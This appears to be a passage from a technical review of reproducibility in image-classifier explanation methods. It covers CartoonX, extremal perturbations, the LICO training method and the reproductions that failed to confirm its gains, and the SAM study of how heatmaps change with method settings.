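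For an image, the wavelet transform records horizontal, vertical and diagonal differences at each scale. Photographs consist largely of smooth areas separated by edges, and wavelets can describe such pictures with relatively few coefficients. Mathematicians call these pictures cartoon-like, which is where CartoonX gets its name.

Let $h$ be the $k$ wavelet coefficients of the image, $s$ the mask over them, $W^{-1}$ the step that turns coefficients back into pixels, and $\Phi$ the classifier. CartoonX solves

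$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^k}\; \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[d\big(\Phi(x),\,\Phi(W^{-1}(s\odot h+(1-s)\odot v))\big)\Big]+\lambda\|s\|_1$$

The first term is the distortion, which measures how far the classifier's output moves when random noise $v$ replaces the coefficients that the mask drops. The second is the size of the mask times $\lambda$. The search starts with every coefficient fully kept. At each step it draws fresh noise, rebuilds the image, runs the classifier and adjusts the mask slightly. Finally, it applies the mask to the coefficients of a greyscale copy of the image and turns the result back into a picture.

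Kolek and colleagues tell readers to treat areas that remain detailed as relevant and areas that turn smooth as irrelevant. In one example, a classifier labels a photograph of a sports car, an SUV and some dogs as "sports car". CartoonX keeps the sports car sharp and blurs the rest, so they conclude that the dogs and the SUV didn't matter. That conclusion depends on $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is 0, dropping detail doesn't improve the search's objective, so CartoonX returns the whole photograph in grey, including the dogs and the SUV.

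They also describe the final picture as sufficient to retain the classifier's decision. The procedure doesn't quite establish this, because the search never runs the classifier on that picture. It runs the classifier on colour images with noise in place of the dropped coefficients, whereas the published picture is grey and has zeros in their place.

### Which settings the paper gives

By the standards of the field in 2022, the paper is detailed. The version that Kolek and colleagues published at the computer vision conference ECCV lists the same experimental settings as the preprint:

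| Setting | What the paper gives |
|---|---|
| Classifiers | MobileNetV3-Small and VGG16, with their ImageNet accuracies |
| Image size | 256 by 256 pixels |
| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate 0.001, 2,000 steps |
| Noise samples per step | 64 |
| Noise | Gaussian, with the image's own mean and spread at each wavelet scale |
| Wavelet | Daubechies 3, five scales, zero-padding |
| Size coefficient, as $\lambda k$ | Between 20 and 80, with no value for individual pictures |
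| Distortion measure | Several options, with none named for the main pictures |

The optimiser's settings also affect the size of the explanation. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, changes each mask value by at most roughly the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.001, a value that starts at 1 needs about 1,000 steps to reach 0. Stopping after 500 steps would leave about half of every coefficient, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

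The product of $\lambda$ and the number of coefficients is easier to transfer between image sizes than $\lambda$ alone. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has about 65,000 coefficients, so $\lambda$ lies between roughly 0.0003 and 0.0012. If a team used the same $\lambda$ instead of the same product on an image twice as wide and twice as high, the penalty for keeping the same share of coefficients would be four times as large.

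The published range still allows very different pictures. Suppose the distortion is the squared change in the predicted class's probability, the first measure the paper suggests. It can't exceed 1, so the objective is at most 1 for a mask that drops everything. The objective can't be higher for the best mask, which limits that mask's average value to $1/(\lambda k)$. This is 5% of the coefficients at $\lambda k = 20$ and 1.25% at $\lambda k = 80$. For comparison, a 64 by 64 pixel thumbnail corresponds to 6.25% of the coefficients and a 32 by 32 one to about 1.6%. CartoonX can use its coefficients for fine detail in one place instead of a thumbnail of everything, but the limit is four times as high at one end of the range as at the other. These limits hold for the exact minimum, and gradient descent may stop short of it.

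The distortion formula is also ambiguous, because the paper's definition averages $d$ over the noise samples but its step-by-step algorithm averages $d^2$. If $d$ is already a squared difference, following the algorithm literally gives the fourth power of the difference. For a probability that changes by 0.5, the distortion is then 0.0625 instead of 0.25. This fourfold reduction favours small masks as much as quadrupling $\lambda$ would.

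Kolek and colleagues examined how their main settings affect the pictures. They found that CartoonX depends less on $\lambda$ than the pixel version does, and that the choice among four distortion measures made no significant difference. Replacing dropped coefficients with zeros gave much less meaningful pictures than replacing them with noise, and the Haar wavelet produced large square blocks. They made all these comparisons by looking at example pictures, so the results help show which settings to worry about but don't measure how much an explanation changes.

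Readers can answer some questions that the paper leaves open by inspecting how the released code computes the mask. In their instructions, Kolek and colleagues point to the file containing the method and to a notebook that produces example explanations, but they mention no script for comparing CartoonX's distortion with that of other methods.

### Two teams repeat the work

Two teams tried to reproduce CartoonX in the 2022 round of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, and both reports appeared in ReScience C in July 2023. Dubbeldam, Eijpe and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of CartoonX*, reran the released program, wrote new code and ran new experiments. They found that the released program's explanations were piecewise smooth, as the CartoonX paper claims.

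Dubbeldam and colleagues had to reimplement the distortion comparison because its code wasn't public. In the original, Kolek and colleagues explained 100 random ImageNet photographs with several methods and ranked each image's coefficients by importance, using wavelet coefficients for CartoonX and pixels for the others. They then kept the top-ranked coefficients, randomised the rest and measured how much the classifier's output changed. CartoonX needed the smallest share of coefficients to keep the output close to the original. Dubbeldam and colleagues reproduced most of these experiments. Some of their numbers didn't match exactly, but CartoonX still had the lower distortion.

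That result still stands, but it is weaker evidence for CartoonX than it looks. One per cent of the wavelet coefficients can describe a recognisable photograph, while one per cent of the pixels is just scattered dots. Wavelets could therefore do better partly because they compress images well, regardless of how well the coefficients are ranked. Kolek and colleagues reply that a random choice of wavelet coefficients does no better than a random choice of pixels. But about three quarters of the coefficients describe the finest details, so a random choice consists mostly of coefficients that add little to a recognisable image. A harder baseline would keep the largest coefficients, as image compression does, without using the classifier. If CartoonX clearly beat that baseline, the improvement could be attributed to its search for relevant coefficients.

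Dubbeldam and colleagues also tested the claim that CartoonX is model-agnostic, meaning that it works for any kind of classifier. The original experiments used convolutional networks, so the team tried a vision transformer and found the explanations almost as good overall. Eriksson and colleagues got much worse results when they applied Grad-CAM to a vision transformer. CartoonX has an advantage because it only needs the gradient of the output with respect to the input and doesn't depend on how the layers in between are arranged. Kolek and colleagues acknowledge that it needs this gradient, which limits it to differentiable classifiers. RISE doesn't have this limit because it only runs the classifier on masked images.

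Speed was the only thing Dubbeldam and colleagues tried and failed to improve. Kolek and colleagues had measured 45 seconds per explanation on a Titan RTX graphics card, compared with half a second for Integrated Gradients. They used 16 noise samples per step for that measurement but 64 in their other experiments, so the main pictures probably took considerably longer. Dubbeldam and colleagues started the search from several simple guesses at the mask instead of a mask that keeps everything, but none of them shortened it. Kolek and colleagues had suggested a more ambitious idea, which was to train a neural network to predict a good starting mask.

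Dubbeldam and colleagues could run the code easily, but they write that some hyperparameters and implementation details were unclear from both the paper and the code. They contacted the original authors, who cleared up most of these points. The reproduction is good evidence that the method works as claimed, but it doesn't show that a team could repeat all the experiments from the published material alone.

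Taslimi, Foeng and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of 'CartoonX'*, set out to verify a similar list of claims. According to their abstract, the claims are that CartoonX can extract visual explanations from image classifiers, that it reveals piecewise smooth regions where earlier methods mark scattered pixels, and that its distortion is lower. The list doesn't include model-agnosticism. The abstract gives no results, so it can't count as a second confirmation.

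### Are the pictures easier to interpret?

Taslimi and colleagues describe the smoothness claim as being about what the explanations contain. Dubbeldam and colleagues add that smooth explanations are supposed to be easier for people to interpret, and they report that most of the explanations gave valuable insights. That is their own judgment, and their summary of the methods mentions no test with other people. By Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, this judgment concerns plausibility and doesn't establish whether the explanations are faithful.

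The original claim has a similar basis. An earlier paper on the method, *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021), states that the experiments confirm that CartoonX is "overall more interpretable" than pixel masks, and refers to a figure. The 2022 paper omits that sentence from the corresponding passage and argues there only that CartoonX is more appropriate for images. Elsewhere, it still says that CartoonX consistently produces interpretable explanations on random photographs.

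Its most striking examples are classification errors. MobileNetV3-Small labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper", and Kolek and colleagues see a baby in place of the dog in the CartoonX picture. They suggest that the network may have associated diapers with babies, and babies with the way the man is holding the dog. They may be right, but anyone who has just read the word "diaper" is primed to see a baby in a blurred bundle in a man's arms. A fairer test would be to show people the CartoonX picture without the label and ask them to guess the label. Kolek and colleagues do include explanations they could make no sense of, and note that other methods usually did no better on those images.

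*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* and Dubbeldam and colleagues both judged the explanations favourably. But a later paper, *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022), finds that CartoonX leaves blurry areas that can be quite difficult to interpret. These areas are ambiguous because a single coefficient at the coarsest of the five scales covers a patch at least 32 pixels wide. If the search keeps that coefficient because of an object, a smooth grey area also remains around the object, and readers can't tell whether that area mattered.

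The paper proposes a successor to CartoonX called ShearletX, so emphasizing CartoonX's weaknesses helps its case. ShearletX replaces wavelets with shearlets, which represent edges better. The paper also finds that CartoonX has no clear advantage over smooth pixel masks, and objects that the two were never compared before. The objection is fair, because in 2022 Kolek and colleagues compared CartoonX with pixel masks that had no smoothness constraint, and such masks are almost bound to be speckled.

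### Fixing the area instead of the price

Smooth pixel masks go back to Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. They dropped the price on size and fixed the size itself:

$$m_a=\arg\max_{m\in\mathcal{M},\;\|m\|_1=a\,n}\; f_c\big(m\odot x+(1-m)\odot v\big)$$

The method looks for the mask with the highest class score among all sufficiently smooth masks $\mathcal{M}$ that keep a fraction $a$ of the image's $n$ pixels. This mask is called an extremal perturbation.

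Gradient descent can't easily enforce an exact limit on area, so the method sorts the mask values and penalises their distance from a template. For four pixels and an area of 50%, the template is 0, 0, 1, 1. A mask with values 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 becomes 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 after sorting, and its squared distance from the template is 0.22. This penalty also needs a weight, but any large enough weight should give about the same area.

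In the four-pixel example, an area of 50% always selects the pixels that contribute 0.5 and 0.3. Multiplying all the contributions by ten doesn't change the selection, so the same setting can be used for different images and for scores on different scales. It also helps people reproduce work from an incomplete paper, because they can estimate the area from a printed heatmap but can't estimate $\lambda$ that way.

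If the mask's area is fixed at 50% and one of the four pixels carries all the evidence, the mask must still include a second pixel, which readers may take to be important. One remedy is to compute masks for several areas and choose the smallest that keeps enough of the score, but the threshold for "enough" is another setting. In the example, keeping at least 80% of the intact score takes two pixels, 90% takes three and 95% takes all four.

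CartoonX could in principle use a fixed size too. Kolek and colleagues start from a definition that allows the mask at most a given number of coefficients, but they replace that limit with $\lambda$ because the exact problem is too hard to compute. CartoonX doesn't need a smoothness term, or a coefficient to weight it, because wavelets favour piecewise smooth pictures by construction. But it does need a type of wavelet, a number of scales and a padding rule.

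Extremal perturbations have more settings than their short formula suggests. To reproduce a result, another team needs the area or list of areas, the smoothness and resolution of the mask, the optimiser and its number of steps, and the choice between logit and probability. It also needs to know what replaced the hidden pixels and, if this was a blurred copy, how strong the blur was.

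## LICO: a training method whose published gains did not reappear

CartoonX and extremal perturbations explain classifiers that are already trained. In *LICO*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2023) instead changed the training so that ordinary methods such as Grad-CAM would produce clearer heatmaps. They reported better heatmaps and slightly higher accuracy. Two teams at the University of Amsterdam later reimplemented LICO from the paper and incomplete code, but neither found a consistent gain in heatmaps or accuracy.

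### Two extra losses

The labels in an ordinary training set do not show how classes are related, so "sparrow" differs from "finch" exactly as much as from "lorry". Lei and colleagues take these relations from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on a very large number of images paired with text. CLIP's text encoder turns words into vectors (lists of numbers), and related words tend to get similar vectors. LICO keeps this encoder fixed and trains the image classifier so that its internal features fit the text vectors. Only the image classifier remains after training, so LICO does not slow down predictions.

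The text for each image is a prompt of 12 learnable vectors, which stand in for words, followed by the class name. A small extra network converts the encoder's output to the size of one feature map. For ResNet-50, that size is 49 numbers, one for each cell of a 7 by 7 grid.

The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{MM}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{OT}$$

with $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1$. Cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$, is the usual classification loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability.

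The manifold-matching loss, $\mathcal{L}_{MM}$, compares how the images in a training batch relate to each other with how their texts do. For each image $i$ it takes the distance $D$ from that image's features $F_i$ to the features of every image in the batch, and converts the distances into shares that sum to one:

$$A^F_{ij}=\frac{\exp(-D(F_i,F_j)/\tau)}{\sum_s \exp(-D(F_i,F_s)/\tau)}$$

Nearby images get large shares, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the shares fall with distance. The same formula applied to the text features gives $A^G$. The loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares, which measures their mismatch and is zero when they agree. If the texts for "sparrow" and "finch" lie close together, lowering this loss brings sparrow and finch images together too.

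The optimal-transport loss, $\mathcal{L}_{OT}$, works inside a single image. It pairs the image's feature maps $f_n$ with the prompt's text vectors $g_m$ at the lowest total cost:

$$\min_T \sum_n\sum_m T_{nm}\,c(f_n,g_m)$$

Here $T_{nm}$ is how much of feature map $n$ is matched to text vector $m$, and $c$ is the cost of that match. Suppose two feature maps each have half of the total weight, and so do two text vectors, A and B. The first map has a cost of 0.1 with A and 0.9 with B, and the second has a cost of 0.8 with A and 0.3 with B. The plan with the lowest total cost matches the first map to A and the second to B. Its total is half of 0.1 plus half of 0.3, or 0.2, while the opposite pairing has a total of 0.85. Training then reduces the 0.2 by making each map more similar to its matched text vector. Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from feature maps, so Lei and colleagues expected a cleaner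 heatmap if each map corresponded to a particular part of the text.

### The gains that Lei and colleagues reported

Their heatmap results are insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet, multiplied by 100, with an overall score that subtracts deletion from insertion. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, LICO raised insertion from 53.5 to 57.1 but worsened deletion from 13.3 to 15.1, so the overall score rose from 40.2 to 42.0. It also rose for the other four methods with a complete comparison, by between 0.2 and 4.3 points. (The paper's table seems to swap the baseline overall scores of RISE and another method, Score-CAM, but both still improve after correction.)

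The accuracy gains were small. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.13% to 76.27%, which means it classified 70 more of the 50,000 validation images correctly. The paper does not report how much that figure varied over repeated runs. The largest gain on a full dataset of small images was from 80.9% to 82.2%, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy rose from 95.6% to 95.8%. Lei and colleagues concluded that LICO helps more when there are more classes.

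They also wrote that LICO improved every result with limited training data, but in their own table, one of the two networks fell from 23.7% to 21.4% with 2,500 labelled CIFAR-100 images.

### What Fletcher and colleagues measured

Fletcher, van der Klis and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility study of "LICO"*, trained classifiers with and without the extra losses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They used Wide ResNets, which have more feature maps per layer than ordinary ResNets, and ran each training three times with different random seeds. They also did one run on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes but only 20% of the images. These are their overall scores, with the baseline first and LICO second:

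| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25.8 / 28.2 | 9.9 / 1.7 | 41.5 / 42.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.8 / 23.6 | 6.5 / 4.2 | 40.9 / 39.9 |
| Imagenette | 54.1 / 49.0 | 23.3 / 21.0 | 34.7 / 34.5 |
| ImageNet (20%) | 27.3 / 20.4 | 22.4 / 18.8 | no score |

Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM with different weights. Fletcher and colleagues report a baseline of 26.2 for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, but the baseline calculated from their insertion and deletion scores is 24.8. LICO's deficit is smaller against this lower baseline.

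LICO did better in two of the eleven comparisons, both on CIFAR-10, one with Grad-CAM and one with RISE. With Grad-CAM, insertion rose from 63.0 to 63.6 and deletion improved from 37.3 to 35.4. A separate CIFAR-10 experiment in the same report also favoured LICO with Grad-CAM, by 30.1 to 25.8, so this advantage may be real. With RISE, that experiment favoured the baseline, by 35.7 to 34.0. The RISE baseline had scored 41.5 in the main experiment, almost six points higher on the same dataset. Fletcher and colleagues give no spread for these scores, so a one-point difference in the table means little.

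Accuracy fell slightly with LICO on all four datasets, for example from 93.9% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.1% to 77.3% on CIFAR-100. Most of these drops are about as large as the variation between runs. The drop was much larger when training on 2,500 CIFAR-100 images, from 28.5% to 18.6%. Lei and colleagues had reported a rise from 32.3% to 35.5% for a Wide ResNet with the same number of labels. Fletcher and colleagues suspect that the original experiment included a step that the paper doesn't describe.

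Fletcher and colleagues did reproduce one part of the original. When they used the manifold-matching loss without the optimal-transport loss, accuracy rose from 87.3% to 88.0% on Imagenette and from 77.7% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100. Lei and colleagues had also found that manifold matching alone does better than optimal transport alone, though their best result used both. In a grid of 25 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on CIFAR-100, the two best had $\beta = 0$. The problem seems to come mainly from the optimal-transport loss, which is also where the paper and the released code disagree most.

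### Paper and code

The released code lacked the training loop, the manifold-matching loss and two of the networks. Fletcher and colleagues wrote the missing parts they needed. They also found that the released code did something different from what the paper described.

According to the paper, the optimal-transport loss matches an image's feature maps with the separate text vectors of its prompt. The code instead reduces the whole prompt to one vector per class. Fletcher and colleagues think this makes the loss meaningless, and the formula shows why. With a single text vector $g$, each of the $N$ feature maps has to send all its weight there, so only one plan exists and the minimum is just an average:

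$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n c(f_n,g)$$

In the earlier example, if B were the only text vector, the loss would be 0.6 however well the maps matched A. Lowering the loss pushes both maps towards B. LICO is meant to match different feature maps to different parts of the text, but this version of the loss makes them all alike. The code also gives each class its own learnable part of the prompt, whereas the paper describes one shared by all classes.

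Fletcher and colleagues tried the released optimal-transport code and then wrote their own version from the paper's description. Neither reproduced the published gains. Fletcher's team can't tell which version Lei and colleagues used for the published results, so code that correctly follows the paper might still differ from the code used in the experiments.

The second Amsterdam team, Bartak, Szewczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Languange-Image COnsistency"*, found some code for the manifold-matching loss, but it lacked a minus sign. For distances of 0, 1 and 2 and a temperature of 1, the LICO paper's formula gives shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the minus sign, the order reverses and the most distant image gets 0.67.

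They also noticed a problem with the method as the paper describes it. CLIP's text encoder processes a prompt from left to right, so the encoding at each position doesn't depend on anything that comes later. The class name comes last, so the 12 vectors before it have the same encoding for every class. The optimal-transport loss therefore matches the feature maps mostly to encodings that carry no information about the class. When Bartak and colleagues moved the class name to the front, the heatmaps improved compared with standard LICO, but accuracy fell. Giving each class its own learnable vectors, as the released code does, improved both slightly.

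Lei and colleagues also don't give the depth or width of the Wide ResNet they used in the CIFAR experiments, and refer to two earlier papers for the settings. Fletcher and colleagues looked up those papers and chose a depth of 28, with a widening factor of 2 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for CIFAR-100. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so choosing the wrong one of these two factors would change the size of the network about sixteenfold.

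The paper doesn't define the matching cost $c$ either, or explain how the features are normalised. Bartak and colleagues found that the optimal-transport loss grows with the length of the feature vectors, and had to rescale the vectors to keep training stable. The published $\beta = 1$ can therefore give a strong or a weak penalty depending on that scaling, much as the effect of CartoonX's $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the distortion.

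Fletcher and colleagues emailed the original authors, Lei and colleagues, for more than four weeks. The partial code appeared after Fletcher's group pointed out that the repository was empty, but nobody answered the group's questions. Bartak and colleagues, who date the first public code to 12 January 2024, sent questions by email and on GitHub and got no answer during their study. Lei and colleagues do not appear to have published a response to either reproduction.

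### The temperature

Lei and colleagues let training choose the temperature $\tau$ in the manifold-matching loss. Fletcher and colleagues point out that this offers a way to reduce the loss without improving the features. As $\tau$ grows, every distance divided by $\tau$ approaches zero, so every exponential approaches 1 and every share approaches $1/B$, where $B$ is the number of images in the batch:

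$$\lim_{\tau\to\infty}\frac{\exp(-D/\tau)}{\sum_{s=1}^{B}\exp(-D_s/\tau)}=\frac{1}{B}$$

This happens to the images and the texts alike. Both sets of shares become uniform, they agree perfectly, and the loss is zero.

Suppose one image lies at distances 0, 1 and 2 from the three images in a batch, including itself, while its text lies at distances 0, 2 and 1 from their texts. The second item is then closer by image, and the third is closer by text. With these distances fixed, the mismatch is 0.155 at $\tau = 1$, 0.003 at $\tau = 10$ and 0.00003 at $\tau = 100$.

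In an appendix, Lei and colleagues plot the divergence falling steadily during training on CIFAR-10 and take this as evidence that the image features are approaching the text features. If the plotted values include the learned temperature, a rising temperature could produce the same curve.

To see whether this matters in practice, Fletcher and colleagues fixed $\tau$ at 1 and retrained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 93.5% for a learned temperature and 93.6% without LICO. The overall heatmap scores were lower with the fixed temperature for all three explanation methods: 28.7 against 30.1 for Grad-CAM, 0.0 against 2.2 for Grad-CAM++ and 31.4 against 34.0 for RISE. The flaw in the formula therefore doesn't explain the missing gains. Fletcher and colleagues do not report what value the learned temperature reached, so it may never have grown large enough to do harm. Bartak and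 colleagues limited the temperature's range from the start, following CLIP's code, and still found no benefit.

### How far the two failures count against LICO

Fletcher and colleagues' networks were less accurate than the originals even without LICO. Their baseline reached 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and 78.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.6% and 80.9% for Lei and colleagues. These gaps of 1.7 and 2.8 points can't come from a mistake in the LICO losses, because the baseline doesn't use them. They are also larger than the gains of 0.2 and 1.3 points that the team was trying to reproduce. Something in the ordinary training set-up was different, and a small benefit from LICO could depend on that difference.

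The ImageNet comparison is weaker still, with one run on a fifth of the data. The report's main text names ResNet-18 for ImageNet, but the caption of the accuracy table gives ResNet-50 for the baseline. On the full dataset, Lei and colleagues' ResNet-50 is more than six points more accurate than their ResNet-18, so a comparison between the two networks would not isolate LICO's effect. Fletcher and colleagues found a gap of only 1.6 points between baseline and LICO, which suggests that they used the same network for both, but the report does not confirm this. They conclude only that nobody can reproduce the paper from its current text and public code.

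Bartak and colleagues strengthen that conclusion. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-S50, which has 50 ImageNet classes at full resolution, and used three seeds for the most important ImageNet-S50 models. With LICO, the overall score for Grad-CAM on ImageNet-S50 fell from 48.4 to 44.3. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 81.6%, which is within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 73.1%, though they trained for 100 passes through the data, while Lei and colleagues used 200.

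The two teams wrote their programs separately but relied on the same ambiguous paper and partial code, so they may have misunderstood the method in the same way. Neither trained on all of ImageNet, where Lei and colleagues reported their insertion and deletion gains, so those gains remain unconfirmed. There is evidence against the broader claim that LICO consistently improves accuracy, because neither team reproduced the improvement on CIFAR-100, the dataset that was supposed to show it best.

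### Overlap with the object

Both teams also checked how well the heatmaps fit the outline of the object. Fletcher and colleagues used PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs with outlines, and computed intersection over union, which is the area the heatmap and the outline share divided by the total area they cover. The baseline averaged 0.185 over three runs and LICO averaged 0.141, about 24% lower.

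This measure depends on how bright the heatmap is. A heatmap that covers exactly the right four cells scores 1 at full brightness and 0.5 at half brightness. Fletcher and colleagues show a faint heatmap in the right place and note that it would score badly. Bartak and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the share of the heatmap's total value inside the outline, which brightness doesn't affect. LICO scored lower on their measure too, at 0.396 compared with 0.459 for the baseline.

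Lei and colleagues claimed that LICO's heatmaps cover objects more completely, and supported this by testing whether the salient pixels fall inside boxes drawn around objects. LICO improved the score by 0.2 points for Grad-CAM and by at most 1.6 for the other methods. Overlap is the right kind of evidence for a claim about location, but the two reproductions contradict the claim on their datasets.

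In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) examined a separate question, whether the heatmaps are faithful. They used CGC, an earlier training method that Lei and colleagues had compared with LICO. CGC adds a loss that makes the heatmap of a flipped or cropped image match the flipped or cropped heatmap of the original. Akter and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise three types of brain tumour in MRI scans, with and without CGC, and compared the Grad-CAM heatmaps with tumour outlines drawn by radiologists.

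| Measure | Baseline | CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest pixel inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the heatmap inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Effect of removing whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heatmaps moved towards the tumours, but the three measures of faithfulness gave conflicting results about whether the heatmaps had become more faithful. The differences in insertion and deletion are no larger than the variation across the five patient splits, so the experiment doesn't prove that faithfulness stayed the same. It also covers only one dataset and one random seed. But it shows that a clear gain in overlap can come without a clear gain in faithfulness. Earlier work had found that a classifier can predict the tumour type in this dataset from parts of the scan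 outside the tumour. A faithful heatmap of such a classifier would score lower on overlap, as would the heatmap that marks the road in Petsiuk and colleagues' car example.

The same reasoning limits what the low overlap shows about LICO. LICO changes the classifier, so a heatmap with more weight on the background may accurately reflect a classifier that uses the background more. That would be a fault in the classifier, and the overlap score can't distinguish it from a fault in the heatmap.

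Insertion and deletion scores don't establish whether LICO improves heatmaps, because Petsiuk and colleagues designed them to compare explanation methods on one classifier, and LICO changes the classifier. If LICO left the order of the pixels in a heatmap unchanged but lowered every probability by a fifth, an insertion score of 0.60 would become 0.48 and a deletion score of 0.20 would become 0.16. The overall score, insertion minus deletion, would drop from 0.40 to 0.32. In Fletcher and colleagues' ImageNet run, both of Grad-CAM's scores fell with LICO, from 32.6 to 24.7 for insertion and from 5.3 to 4.4 for deletion, so lower confidence may account for part of the drop in the overall score.

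Bartak and colleagues showed how a bad classifier can get an excellent (low) deletion score. They put a small red dot in the corner of every image of one class and trained a classifier, which came to rely on the dot. The deletion score for that class was 0.026, compared with 0.129 for the whole dataset, because removing a few pixels destroyed the prediction. The heatmap correctly marked the dot, but the low score doesn't make this classifier preferable to one that recognises the object.

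Lei and colleagues found the opposite case in their own examples. In some photographs with several objects of the target class, LICO's heatmaps covered all the objects but had worse insertion and deletion scores than the baseline's. They called this "paradoxical to human cognition" and suspected that the cause was CLIP's text encoder, which they had not adapted to the task. A simpler explanation is that one dog is enough for the classifier to predict "dog". A person would mark every dog, but a heatmap that ranks the pixels of a single dog first will raise the probability of "dog" sooner.

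## Changing the settings of established methods: the SAM experiments

Neither LICO team could say which of many differences made its results depart from the published ones. It is easier to isolate a setting's effect by changing only that setting and keeping the classifier and image fixed. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) did this with established explanation methods and measured how much the heatmaps changed.

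### The design

The SAM experiments covered seven methods. The plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input have no settings to change, and for Integrated Gradients the experiments varied only the number of repetitions. The main experiments cover SmoothGrad, occlusion with a sliding patch, LIME and meaningful perturbation. LIME divides an image into regions of similar colour, called superpixels, and greys out random sets of them. It then uses the classifier's scores for these altered images to estimate how much each region contributes.

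For each image, Bansal and colleagues made a reference heatmap and compared it with heatmaps that differed in one setting:

| Method | Setting | Reference | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Number of noisy copies | 50 | 100, 200, 500, 800 |
| SmoothGrad | Noise level | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| Occlusion | Patch width in pixels, wide range | 29 | 5, 17, 41, 53 |
| Occlusion | Patch width in pixels, narrow range | 53 | 52, 54 |
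| LIME | Random seed | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| LIME | Number of masked copies | 500 | 1,000 |
| Meaningful perturbation | Blur radius | 10 | 5, 30 |
| Meaningful perturbation | Iterations | 300 | 10, 150, 450 |
| Meaningful perturbation | Random seed | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

A second team could plausibly choose most of these values. Stopping meaningful perturbation after 10 iterations is a harsher test, since few users would stop so early.

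The experiments used two ordinary classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and a robust version of each. The robust versions came from adversarial training, which trains a classifier on images altered slightly to increase its error as much as possible. This lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 68.9% to 50.9% for GoogLeNet and from 75.6% to 56.3% for ResNet-50. The test images were 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly.

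Bansal and colleagues scored the similarity of two heatmaps in three ways. Spearman correlation compares how the heatmaps rank the pixels, another measure compares the directions of their edges, and the structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure. SSIM is 1 for identical heatmaps. The paper gives exact averages only for SSIM, and only for some of the settings:

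| Setting changed | GoogLeNet | Robust GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, number of copies | 0.642 | 0.965 | 0.785 | 0.978 |
| Occlusion, wide range | 0.621 | 0.654 | 0.824 | 0.687 |
| Occlusion, narrow range | 0.922 | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.989 |
| LIME, seed | 0.586 | 0.713 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| Meaningful perturbation, seed | 0.741 | 0.957 | 0.722 | 0.948 |

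On the ordinary classifiers, changing LIME's random seed altered its heatmaps more, on average, than varying the patch width over the wide range altered those of occlusion. The comparison is rough because occlusion often produces nearly blank maps, which count as similar to each other.

*SAM* presents results for the remaining settings as charts and a few example pictures with their SSIM values. The examples are the photographs on which the ordinary and the robust ResNet-50 differed most, so their values show how bad the instability can get and aren't typical.

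### Why the heatmaps changed

The random error in SmoothGrad's average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of noisy copies, so using 800 copies instead of 50 cuts the error to a quarter. Two teams that use enough copies will therefore get nearly the same heatmap. In the worst example, ResNet-50 heatmaps made with different numbers of copies had an SSIM of 0.36 but still looked much alike.

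Unlike the number of noisy copies, the noise level changes the quantity that SmoothGrad estimates. Suppose a class score rises with a pixel's brightness up to 0.5 and then stays flat, and the plain gradient at the pixel's brightness of 0.4 is 1. With a noise level of 0.1, the pixel stays below 0.5 in about 84% of the noisy copies, so the average gradient is 0.84. With a noise level of 0.3, it is 0.63. Averaging more copies would not remove this difference. In the example picture for this setting, the SSIM was 0.23 on ResNet-50 and 0.85 on its robust version.

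To show how patch width affects occlusion heatmaps, Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank heatmaps because none of them hid enough of the ball to affect the classifier. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch, because a wider patch can overlap the ball when its centre is farther away. A 5-pixel patch overlaps the ball when its centre is within a zone 23 pixels across. For a 53-pixel patch, the zone is 71 pixels across.

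How they enlarged the map may add to this. The patch moved three pixels at a time, which by their formula gives 74 positions across a 224-pixel image for the smallest patch and 58 for the largest. They then stretched this grid to the full image. The centre of a 53-pixel patch can't get closer than 26 pixels to the border, so stretching the grid pushes the outer parts of the map outwards. Even a one-pixel change in patch width can alter the grid, since a 54-pixel patch has 57 positions.

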